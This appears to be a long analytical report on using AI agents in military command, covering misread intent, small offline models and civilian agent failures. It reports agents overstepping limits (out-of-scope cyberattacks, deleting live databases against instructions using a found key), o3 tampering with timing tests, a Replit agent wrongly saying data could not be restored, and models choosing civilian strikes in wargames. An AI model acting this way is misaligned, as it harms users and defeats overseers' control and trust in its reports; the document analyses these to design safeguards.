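An agent can start from correct facts, get every step right and still write a bad plan because it has misunderstood what the commander wanted. Commanders leave a lot out of their orders and expect subordinates to work out the rest. Officers sometimes misread a commander's intent too, but they can guard against this in ways that an agent can't.

### Why orders are incomplete

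Commander's intent is part of what the US Army and many of its allies call mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. In a US Army order, the intent states the purpose, key tasks and end state. Leaders two levels down should understand it, so that a company commander who has lost contact with the battalion can still act as the brigade commander would want.

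Many of the gaps in such an order are deliberate. A general who writes an order on Monday can't know which road the enemy will block on Thursday, while the captain at the roadblock will see it. A more detailed order would also take longer to write and read, and the captain might follow an instruction that no longer made sense. The Army therefore expects "disciplined initiative", meaning that subordinates may depart from the plan but must stay within the intent.

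Commanders leave out other things because everyone already knows them. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone gives the example of avoiding casualties, which a commander rarely has to mention. Officers with the same education and history can leave a lot unsaid, but allies from different military cultures may make different assumptions.

Human subordinates use shared training and experience to fill gaps in an order. Years of shared training give phrases like "secure the village" a familiar meaning, and a major who has worked for the same general for a year knows which risks the general accepts. If the order is still unclear, the major can ask what it means. Officers have good reason to ask because they answer for their mistakes, whereas Freestone points out that nobody can court-martial an agent.

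An agent may give the textbook definition of "secure" more accurately than a new lieutenant, since many military manuals are public and were probably in its training data. But it can't use what the general said at dinner last week unless someone wrote it down and gave the agent access.

### Balaclava and Gettysburg

Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg as disasters that followed from vague orders. The orders were vague in different ways, and the difference affects what a staff can do about an agent that misreads a commander's intent.

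At Balaclava in the Crimea, on 25 October 1854, the British commander Lord Raglan could see from a hill that Russian troops were about to remove guns they had captured that morning. He sent his cavalry a written order to advance rapidly and try to stop the enemy carrying away the guns. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, could not see them. He asked Captain Nolan, who had brought the order, which guns Raglan meant, but Nolan answered only with an unclear gesture. Lucan took the order to mean the Russian battery at the far end of the valley and sent the Light Brigade against it, with more Russian guns firing from both sides. Of about 670 men, about 110 died.

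"The guns" had two possible meanings. The right one was obvious from Raglan's hill, but even an excellent cavalry officer could not have worked it out from the valley. Lucan's own mistake was to order the charge after he had noticed the ambiguity and failed to get an answer.

On 1 July 1863, the first day at Gettysburg, Confederate troops drove Union forces through the town and onto Cemetery Hill. Robert E. Lee later wrote that he had told General Richard Ewell to take the hill if he found it practicable, but to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived. Ewell did not attack. His men were tired, one of his three divisions was still on the road, and he had reports of Union troops on his flank. The Union army kept the hill and won the battle two days later.

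Ewell knew which hill Lee meant and that the decision was his. If he made a mistake, it was one of judgment, and historians still disagree about whether an attack would have succeeded. Ewell had only recently taken over part of Stonewall Jackson's corps. Jackson, who had died in May, had been used to Lee's style and might have read the same words as encouragement to attack.

If an agent picks the wrong guns, clearer wording or a single question can solve the problem. Clearer wording won't help an agent that wrongly decides an attack is practicable, because the commander has delegated a judgment that the agent makes badly, so the staff has to keep that decision for an officer.

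### Four failures

Agents misread intent in at least four ways. Suppose a commander tells an agent to keep the northern road open so that a medical convoy can reach the port by noon.

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| It follows the letter of the order against its purpose | It bars all vehicles from the road, including the convoy, so that nothing can block it |
| It extends the task beyond its authority | It sends a neighbouring brigade's engineers to clear the road |
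| It holds to an intent that has changed | The commander redirects the convoy to an airfield at ten, and the agent keeps sending patrols to the northern road |
| It guesses where it should have asked | Two roads lead north, and it picks one |

The first failure also occurs in programming. In tests in 2025, METR gave OpenAI's o3 the task of making a program run faster, and o3 sometimes tampered with the timing instead. When METR asked whether the user wanted this, the model answered no. A staff therefore can't assume that an agent will serve a task's purpose just because it can state that purpose.

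An agent may exceed its authority simply because its tools allow it to. In an example from Richard and colleagues, a planning agent proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A simple test would not distinguish this from any other reassignment, such as moving a maintenance company between two rear areas. Unless someone has defined which units the agent may move, it can in practice move any unit that the tasking system gives it access to.

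OpenAI encountered this failure in GPT-6.1 Astra and, on 28 September 2026, shelved the model's planned October release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in internal tests the model continued with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It is unclear how often the model overstepped.

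More has been reported about its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested in simulated cyberattacks. In some runs, the model kept attacking targets after its instructions had ruled out everything not listed as in scope, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation. The instructions in these runs were clear, so the problem was different from Lucan's.

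The third failure, following an intent after it has changed, is harder to measure because an agent can do this for a while and still finish the task. Richard and colleagues cite AgentChangeBench, a 2025 benchmark in which simulated customers changed their goals partway through a conversation. Agents could have a high overall success rate and still recover badly from the change, take a long time to adapt, or repeat a lot of work. In a headquarters, an agent that takes twenty minutes to accept a new objective may send out several orders for the old one in that time.

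Some agents also change their priorities when the commander's have not changed. Richard and colleagues note that a change based on new intelligence looks the same from outside as one based on misreading the intent. A staff could require the agent to name the message that led to each change, so an officer can check whether the message justifies it.

The best-known evidence that models guess when instructions are incomplete comes from Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025), who split complete instructions for tasks such as programming into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. The 15 models tested performed 39 percent worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. They tended to fill in missing details too early, write a full answer and then rely on it even when later pieces contradicted it. Military orders often arrive in stages too, with a warning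 order first, then the full order, then shorter orders that change parts of it.

Newer models may do better. A staff can avoid much of the problem by combining all the orders into one current version and giving it to a fresh run of the agent. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces of an instruction into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction.

### Legal limits on targets

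The law of war limits every commander's authority, and subordinates must follow that law even if an order does not mention it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models follow the law's limits on targets. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on military sites, sites with both military and civilian uses, and purely civilian sites such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

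On average, LLaMA-3.1 chose 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, GPT-4o chose 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Depending on the model, between 16.7 and 66.7 percent of the crises included at least one such strike. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a crisis, so these strikes were rare. But a staff that selects a thousand targets a day can't accept even a 1 percent chance per target of picking a hospital.

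The models also became more willing to cause harm as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use and civilian target a casualty figure based on past attacks. The average figure for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The figures are only useful for comparison, but the increase suggests good behaviour in a short test is weak evidence of good behaviour in a long crisis.

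These results reveal little about the tools armed forces use now. All three models are old, and only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear. The models were also playing governments, whereas a targeting agent would work for a staff, and the staff would be unlikely to offer it a refugee camp as an option. The tests do show that a staff can't assume a commercial model will treat the law as a fixed limit, and that models can differ considerably in whether they do.

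### One intent, two plans

Even an agent that respects every limit may have to choose between two reasonable readings of an order. Suppose a brigade commander states this intent on Tuesday: "Stop the enemy flying in reinforcements before we attack the town on Friday. After the attack, the brigade must be ready to continue north."

One plan uses artillery to crater the enemy airfield's runway on Wednesday night. No aircraft can land, the brigade loses nobody, and every battalion is available for Friday. The brigade is also in better condition to continue north.

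The other plan sends a battalion to capture the airfield intact. This stops the reinforcements too, and the brigade can then fly in the fuel it needs to continue north. But the battalion may take losses, and it will miss the attack on the town.

Both plans satisfy every word of the intent, but the brigade can't carry out both. Once the artillery has cratered the runway, capturing it no longer helps with the fuel, and a battalion holding the airfield can't attack the town. An officer who had heard the commander worry about fuel that morning would probably choose the second plan. An agent without that information might produce either plan, and might switch between them from one run to the next.

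The commander could settle the matter by saying whether the brigade needs the runway after Friday. If the answer is in none of the documents, the agent would not find it with more computing time.

### Testing the plan in simulation

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written mission into timed actions for aircraft. One agent proposes routes. A second estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and duration, and a third uses these estimates to assign tasks and launch times to bombers and fighters. Ordinary software checks the plan against hard limits such as ammunition and returns any violations to the third agent to fix. The system then tests the plan in a simulated battle against an enemy that uses its own model to predict where the aircraft will fly.

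The researchers report that IFPV raised mission success from 72 to 86 percent, a relative gain of 19.4 percent, compared with a single language model that writes the plan in one step. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33, a drop of 41.7 percent. Those battles were against a simpler enemy that could not predict the aircraft's paths. Against an enemy that could, IFPV's plans succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the four general models that planned alone.

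Test results can depend heavily on the simulated enemy. In the easier scenario, plans by Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded 4 percent of the time against the predictive enemy, but 67 percent when the language model GLM-5 played the enemy. A staff that tests its plans against a weak opponent will approve many bad plans.

The simulation is also very simple, with a flat map, battles that last at most 20 simulated seconds, and attackers that can't adjust their plan once the battle starts. Human experts ranked seven of IFPV's plans in the same order as the simulation except for swapping the top two, while a language model that read the plans misplaced four. Seven plans are too few for a firm conclusion, but experienced officers may be able to do some of this checking without a simulator.

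IFPV mainly tests whether a plan works, not whether it is what the commander wanted. A mission succeeds if the plan destroys the enemy's command centre, which leaves little room for misreading. In the airfield example, both plans would pass a simulation that counts the enemy aircraft landing before Friday. Cratering the runway would probably score higher, because it loses fewer soldiers. The fuel would affect the result only if someone had already recognised that it was part of the intent and added it to the simulation.

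### What the remedies cost

Armies already have a procedure for catching misreadings before they do damage. In the US Army, subordinates give a confirmation brief right after receiving an order, explaining how they understand the intent and their own tasks. Later they give a back-brief on how they plan to carry out the mission. Freestone wants agents to restate the user's intent in a similar way, or ask clarifying questions, as a minimum safeguard. This takes time, and he accepts that it can't ensure the agent will do what it says.

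A confirmation brief is of little use if it only repeats the order. If an agent says only that it will stop the enemy's reinforcements, the commander cannot tell which plan it prefers. The agent should state what it will do, what this will make impossible, and what it has assumed. In the airfield example, it would report that artillery will crater the runway on Wednesday, that nobody will be able to use the runway for several days, and that it assumes the brigade can continue north without it. The commander could read this in ten seconds and correct that assumption.

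Explicit limits guard against a different failure, an agent exceeding its authority. The staff should enforce them through software permissions wherever possible, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes ignored limits that its instructions stated clearly. For example, an agent that has no means of tasking another brigade's engineers can't send them to clear a road. Freestone would go further by barring agents from issuing orders or working directly with command systems, and by requiring a human to approve any action outside the agent's own system.

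Limits like these also reduce an agent's initiative. An agent that may use only one database can't follow a useful lead into another. OpenAI faced a version of this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave up on tasks less often than earlier models but was worse at staying within its scope. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. A staff that wants both qualities should test for both, though one model can't prove that developers always have to trade one for the other.

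A fixed form with boxes for the unit, place and time removes some ambiguity, but it is less convenient than plain language. Specialists have also tried to develop an unambiguous "battle management language" that people and machines could both use, but Freestone says that none yet works for both.

Freestone concludes that natural language is too ambiguous and too dependent on context for anyone to command agents reliably with it. Ambiguity alone does not justify this conclusion, because armies command people in natural language and mostly succeed. His stronger argument is that people also have shared experience and personal responsibility, which agents lack. Better records could give an agent some of that experience. Freestone himself expects that models able to keep learning from their users would misunderstand them less, although he warns that such learning brings new risks. Responsibility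 has to stay with the officer who uses the agent.

The staff also needs a rule for when an agent should stop and ask. In principle, a question is worthwhile if

q × L > D

where q is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and D is the cost of waiting for an answer. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the brigade needs the runway, and that losing it would delay the move north by five days. The expected loss is one day, so even an hour's wait is worth it. If the agent has to choose between two equally good parking areas, a wrong guess costs almost nothing and it should simply choose.

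An agent can't apply this formula well by itself, because its stated confidence is often a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. The staff should instead tie the rule to conditions that ordinary software or an officer can recognise. The rule could require an agent to ask before any action that nobody can undo, that uses another unit's resources, or that departs from a stated priority. The list has to be short, since an agent that asks about everything saves its officers no time.

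Sometimes the agent will get no answer, perhaps because the link to headquarters is down. Mission command exists partly for this situation, but a human subordinate has much more information to judge by than an agent does. The agent's safest default is to keep both plans possible for as long as it can. In the airfield example, it could prepare the artillery fire and the battalion's move on Wednesday and leave the runway intact until an officer chooses or the first enemy transport aircraft are on their way.

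## Small models on cut-off or damaged networks

When the link to headquarters goes down, an agent whose model runs in a distant data centre stops working. A forward unit can avoid this with an edge model, which is small enough to run on local hardware such as a laptop. But small models contain less knowledge and make more errors, and a unit without a link has fewer ways to notice those errors.

### Why forward units lose the link

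An enemy can destroy a data centre, cut a cable or jam a radio. Even a working radio is dangerous to use, because the enemy can locate the transmitter and fire at it. Submarines stay silent for the same reason, and Defense One (2026) reports that a developer of models that run without a network connection is working with the Navy to install its software on submarines and warships. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) point out in *EdgeRunner 20B* that security rules can also keep classified data off the available network, even in peacetime.

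Agents need far more bandwidth than chatbots, because the software may send the growing record of the task back to the model at every step. FitzGerald and colleagues assume that a typical agent task takes 15 calls to the model and about 628,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input. At four characters per token, that is 2.5 megabytes. An older tactical radio that carries 16 kilobits a second would take about 21 minutes to send it. Keeping the record at the data centre and sending only new text would take much less time.

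### Making a model fit

A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. The device has to hold them in memory, so the memory required depends on how many there are and how many bits each one takes. For 20 billion parameters:

20 billion × 16 bits = 320 billion bits = 40 gigabytes

20 billion × 4 bits = 80 billion bits = 10 gigabytes

Developers can train a model with fewer parameters from the start, or use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output of a larger one. A third method, quantisation, rounds each parameter to fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits.

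Real models rarely have all their parameters rounded to fewer bits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two downloadable models. The smaller has 20.9 billion parameters and stores about 19.1 billion of them at 4.25 bits each. If the rest take 16 bits each, the total is 13.7 gigabytes, which matches the published file size.

This model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the text it is processing also takes up memory. Based on the published design, text at the maximum length of about 131,000 tokens would need roughly 3 gigabytes more, which would not fit. On such a computer, the software has to shorten the record of a long task, and lost context is one reason agents report work they have not done.

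### Loss from size

OpenAI's two models use the same number format, so differences between them do not come from rounding. These are OpenAI's own results at the highest reasoning setting, except for those on the factual questions, for which the card lists no setting.

| Test | 120 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, correct answers | 16.8 percent | 6.7 percent |
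| Short factual questions, wrong answers | 78.2 percent | 91.4 percent |
| Retail customer service with tools | 67.8 percent | 54.8 percent |
| Difficult health conversations | 30.0 percent | 10.8 percent |
| Competition mathematics with tools | 97.9 percent | 98.7 percent |

The small model did as well as the larger one in mathematics but recalled less than half as many facts. It also declined to answer only 2 percent of the factual questions, compared with 5 percent for the larger model. The questions were obscure, and the models could not search for answers. A unit can therefore reduce the problem by storing manuals on the laptop for the model to search. Size may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI also used almost ten times as much computing time to train the larger model.

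### Loss from compression

Researchers isolate the effect of rounding by comparing versions of the same model at different precisions. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that three models recalled facts about as well at 8 bits as at full precision. At 4 bits the models recalled somewhat fewer facts, and within a model family the smaller model lost more.

Compression can harm agents more than such tests suggest. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, found that 4-bit models lost only 1 to 3 percent on tool use and on breaking a task into steps, but 10 to 15 percent on realistic tasks such as simulated science experiments. Accumulated errors may explain part of this, since a 3 percent loss at each of five steps compounds to 14 percent. Compression also harmed plain text less than the structured format that agents often use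 to call tools. Compressed models had trouble finding information in texts longer than 32,000 tokens, and the longest set of documents in MA-Bench would exceed that.

Small models again lost the most performance. One with 3 billion parameters lost up to half its performance on some tasks, while one with 32 billion held steady. Dong and colleagues also found that when a device has at least enough memory for an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, a larger compressed model tends to be a better use of that memory.

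Distillation can also make a model worse at using tools. A version of Qwen2.5-7B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 43.6 percent on tool use, compared with 70 percent for the ordinary version. The researchers attribute the gap to DeepSeek-R1's lack of training with tools, so distilling from a model with that training might avoid the problem.

Rounding a model's weights to too few bits can leave it unable to work as an agent. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models on Polish instructions for using a simulated weather service. At 3 bits, a model with 11 billion parameters completed 71.6 percent of the tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter version that its developers had pruned and distilled from it completed 46.3 percent. At 2 bits, the larger model completed 4.5 percent and the smaller one 14.9 percent. The larger model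 mostly failed by making up a final answer at the first step, which an officer could easily mistake for a finished job. An earlier scoring flaw had made the collapse seem to begin between 4 and 3 bits.

The milder losses are hard to predict. *QuantClaw* (2026) tested six models on 104 agent tasks and found that the effect of lower precision depended heavily on the task. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recovered when tools failed. For one model and prompt, the 4-bit version scored 17.5 percentage points higher than the 8-bit version under one scoring method and 28.3 points lower under another. In *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025), even 8-bit compression made the agent slower overall, because it needed 3.5 times as many retries, although each pass through the model was 45 percent faster.

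Compression can also make a model's stated confidence less accurate. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that 4-bit rounding worsened calibration, especially on questions where the model was already uncertain, and that developers could correct this afterwards. A staff should therefore test and calibrate the exact version it runs on its laptops, because results for the full model may not apply to the compressed one.

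### EdgeRunner 20B

The best-known claim for a military edge model comes from EdgeRunner AI, which further trained OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents. The company reported that the resulting model matched GPT-5 on military tasks, in tests it wrote and ran itself.

| Test set | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
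|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch. AI helped produce the other three sets, and three Army officers checked them.

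A "tie" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant. On the cyber questions at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, but the standard error was 56 percentage points, so a test this small could easily miss a large difference. The evidence is stronger for general knowledge, where EdgeRunner made about 5 percent fewer errors at medium reasoning. On the medical questions, with both models at high reasoning, EdgeRunner made about 69 percent more errors than GPT-5.

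The company withholds the absolute scores and the questions for security reasons, though it offers audits to US military personnel and civil servants. A medic would need the absolute scores to know how often EdgeRunner gets medical questions wrong. If GPT-5 got 2 percent of them wrong, EdgeRunner got about 3 percent wrong, but if GPT-5 got 20 percent wrong, EdgeRunner got about 34 percent wrong.

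The bigger gap is that the military tests contain only questions and answers, which another language model marks. One question is how artillery can return fire when the enemy is disrupting its electronics. A good answer shows knowledge of doctrine, but not whether the model can search a supply database, notice a failed request and report it honestly. This matters because EdgeRunner now also sells an agent, WarClaw, which runs entirely on the device (James, 2026, *EdgeRunner Launches WarClaw Agentic AI & Decision Support*). OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5 with stronger models since the comparison.

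No independent test of EdgeRunner 20B appears to have been published. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports that the company has developed another model with the Army's AI centre, and EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Selected for Dual CRADAs with U.S. Army and U.S. Air Force* announces research agreements with two military laboratories. Both show military interest, but neither is a test result. The closest thing to a field trial involves a different system, RAPID, which airmen built to run on a single offline machine. The U.S. Air Force says RAPID has already provided tactical information during field operations. This is evidence that such a system can work without a network, but it comes from the Air Force's account of its own project.

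### What disconnection adds

Even an excellent local model becomes more out of date the longer it is cut off from the network. The training data for OpenAI's small model ends in June 2024, so the model depends on stored files for anything newer, and those files stop updating when the link fails. If headquarters moves a helicopter landing site because of mines, an agent on a cut-off laptop will keep sending wounded soldiers to the old one.

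A connected agent could pass a difficult question to a larger model or a specialist, but a cut-off agent can ask only the soldiers nearby. Headquarters can't monitor it either, so if the same model misreads the same form in forty platoons, nobody notices the pattern because each platoon sees only its own odd result. When someone finds the fault, each laptop gets the correction only after it reconnects. OpenAI warns that once people have downloaded its open models, it can't add safeguards to them or withdraw them, so an army that uses them needs its own way to replace a faulty version.

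Reconnecting is also dangerous, because units have been changing their own copies of the same records. The laptop should download corrections before the agent acts, and it should mark its reports with both the time of observation and the time of sending.

### Four wounded soldiers and two late reports

Suppose a platoon loses its network link at noon. At 14:00 its medic dictates a report on four wounded soldiers to a local model. The medic says that one soldier has had a tourniquet on his leg since 13:15, but the model writes 13:50. A surgeon needs the correct time to judge how long the leg has been without blood. With a working link, a doctor might have asked about the recorded time within minutes.

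At 15:00 an ambulance crew, also offline, collects soldiers 1 and 2 and records this on a tablet. The tablet reconnects at 18:01 and the platoon's laptop at 18:05. Headquarters now has two true accounts of who was wounded and where they were, but it can merge them into a false one.

| Merging rule | What headquarters sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the reports together | Six wounded | The hospital prepares for two people who do not exist |
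| Keep the report that arrived last | Four wounded, all with the platoon | A helicopter crew risks a flight for four when at most two are there |
| Keep the latest observation | Two wounded, both collected | Soldiers 3 and 4 disappear from the record |
| Track each soldier by number | 1 and 2 collected at 15:00, 3 and 4 last seen at 14:00 | Someone calls the platoon about 3 and 4 |

Only the last rule preserves what the two units knew, including that nobody has reported on soldiers 3 and 4 for four hours. Ordinary software can apply it the same way every time, whereas a language model asked to "combine these reports" might follow any of the four rules. The rule works only if both units use the same numbers for the soldiers and their clocks are correct. If the ambulance crew had labelled its patients A and B, a model could suggest which soldiers they were, but a medic should confirm the match.

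Merging the reports won't correct the tourniquet time, because only one of them mentions it. The laptop should keep the medic's recording with the form, and the medic should read the time back before saving it. Neither step needs a network.

### When a local model is the better choice

A weaker local model can be more useful than a better remote one when the connection is unreliable. Suppose a model in a data centre handles 90 percent of the requests it receives well, but the link works only 60 percent of the time. It then gives good results for 54 percent of all requests, bad results for 6 percent, and none for the rest. A local model that is right 70 percent of the time gives more good results, but it also gives bad ones for 30 percent of requests. Using the remote model when possible and the local one otherwise would give 82 percent good results and 18 percent bad ones.

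Whether that is an improvement depends on what soldiers would do without a model. The extra bad results could outweigh the convenience if a trained medic would otherwise fill in a paper form correctly. But an imperfect translation of a villager's warning may be well worth having when soldiers would otherwise have none. Soldiers also need to see which model produced a result, so they can check the local model's work more carefully.

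Many narrow tasks don't need the largest model, especially if ordinary software does the calculations. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, had models of different sizes write reports on simulated battles. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, usually scored highest when all used the same method. But human graders scored a 32-billion-parameter model that worked in small steps with plotting and calculation tools above the largest model working without them on four of five report types. There were only three human graders, and part of the score was for layout. Still, the result suggests that a forward unit may gain more by dividing a job well than by using a model too large to run on its laptop.

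## What failures of civilian agents predict for military use

Most military failures with agents are probably secret, but some failures at companies are public. In the best-documented cases, agents deleted live data without being asked, or professionals submitted documents citing sources that a model had invented. Whether armed forces should expect similar failures depends on what caused these ones and whether the same causes are present in military work.

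### Deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr, was building an application by describing what he wanted to an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing and, by SaaStr's count, warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

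The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, because Replit had no way to enforce it. Lemkin didn't know that the version he was testing and the live one shared a database. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated test databases from live ones, gave the agent access to its documentation on restoring data, and announced a planning-only mode. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the deletion, but points out that the planning mode still does not enforce a freeze.

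In April 2026 an agent from the company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* gives founder Jer Crane's account. During a routine task, the agent ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to destroy the backups too.

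The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands the user had not requested, but the rule it later quoted mentioned only commands for version-control software. Railway's server carried out the deletion because the key was valid. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the older programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway recovered all the data and extended the delay to that interface. It also recommends its own agent tools as safer, which is in its commercial interest. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

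When users asked what had happened, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. A model generates such an explanation after the event, the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation is weak evidence of the cause. The access key, the missing delay and the shared database are better evidence because engineers could inspect them.

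In a third case, in December 2025, engineers let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes to a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", four people told the Financial Times. This caused a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says that the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one region. By default, Kiro asks before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but the Financial Times reported that this one needed no approval.

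The two accounts are largely compatible. The permissions allowed the deletion, and if the Financial Times is right, Kiro chose it. Amazon has since made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible whether the main fault was in the permissions or in Kiro.

Amazon's retail website then had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes, while Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code was not its root cause. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a mandatory meeting about the outages. In other 2026 cases, agents under evaluation acted on real organisations' systems because someone had misconfigured the tests.

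### Invented sources

In the best-known case of invented citations in a court filing, in 2023, a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents to support a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His firm's brief cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When Schwartz asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was. The safeguard against such errors was the lawyers' duty to read what they cite, but neither Schwartz nor the colleague who signed the brief had done so. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars. OpenAI already warned users that ChatGPT could give incorrect information, but Schwartz testified that he had not realised it could invent cases.

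Deloitte's Australian firm made a similar mistake in a 237-page report for Australia's employment department, dated 4 July 2025. The report cited books and articles that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal judge. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, noticed a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague at his university and on a subject outside her field. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee and maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings.

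The errors entered during what seemed to be clerical work. In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that the team had finished its review before it gave a model the full list of sources and the draft footnotes, and asked it to complete the footnotes in the required style. The team also had a model shorten a summary of a court case, which may be where the invented quotation came from. The employment department had agreed to using AI to analyse computer code, but the letter mentions no such agreement for the footnotes.

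All team members had received training that stressed checking output against the sources. The letter says they reviewed the output and caught some of the errors. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if the team checked the footnotes less thoroughly than the firm's rules required.

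Schwartz did not use an agent and, as far as the letter shows, neither did Deloitte's team. People gave a model a task and submitted its output themselves. Their cases are therefore good evidence of what models invent and what professionals overlook, but they provide no evidence of what an agent does with access to live systems.

### Whether military agents share the causes

These cases are evidence about military use only if military agents run on the same models, the failures come from those models or from common ways of using them, and military conditions do not remove the causes.

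The claim about models is mostly true for the United States. GenAI.mil runs on commercial models, Central Command used Claude through Maven, and even EdgeRunner's offline model started as an OpenAI product. Kane and Chaudhry add that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. However, an agent also depends on its tools and instructions. The PocketOS agent got these from Cursor's software, and a military agent on the same model may have very different ones. Some of the software in Maven, such as image recognition, also has no close counterpart in these civilian cases.

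Hegseth's 30-day rule makes military and civilian models more alike but leaves little time to learn from civilian mistakes. The PocketOS deletion happened more than two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A military staff that adopted the model within 30 days of its release would have been using it for over a month by then.

The second claim is harder to assess because the deletions had more than one cause. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But few engineers would respond to a login problem by searching unrelated files for a key and deleting a storage volume. Damage requires both an attempt and a system that lets it through:

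damage per year = N × a × g

where N is the number of tasks a year, a is the share in which an agent attempts a destructive action that nobody requested, and g is the share of those attempts that the system allows.

GenAI.mil had about 180,000 agent sessions a week in April. If, for illustration, an agent attempted an unrequested deletion in one session out of 100,000, there would be about 94 attempts a year at that level of use. If the software blocked nine out of ten, about nine deletions would go through. The true number could be much lower because many office agents can only read and write text.

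Civilian failures are better evidence of how often a military agent will try a destructive shortcut than of how often the attempt will succeed. The tendency to try comes with the model, although tools and instructions also affect it. Success depends on each organisation's permissions, and companies' mistakes can't show how well a military network's administrators have set theirs. An army could block almost all destructive attempts on a particular database by giving its agents read-only access.

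As for the third claim, military conditions do not remove the reasons models make things up. A secure network keeps outsiders away, but a model running on it writes footnotes the same way and can still invent them. The false report on the Chinese ship partly confirms this, although the analyst used a chatbot, not an agent.

A secure network doesn't by itself prevent deletions. Railway's server carried out the agent's request because it included a valid key, and a military server would do the same for an authorised agent.

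### Where military work is more dangerous

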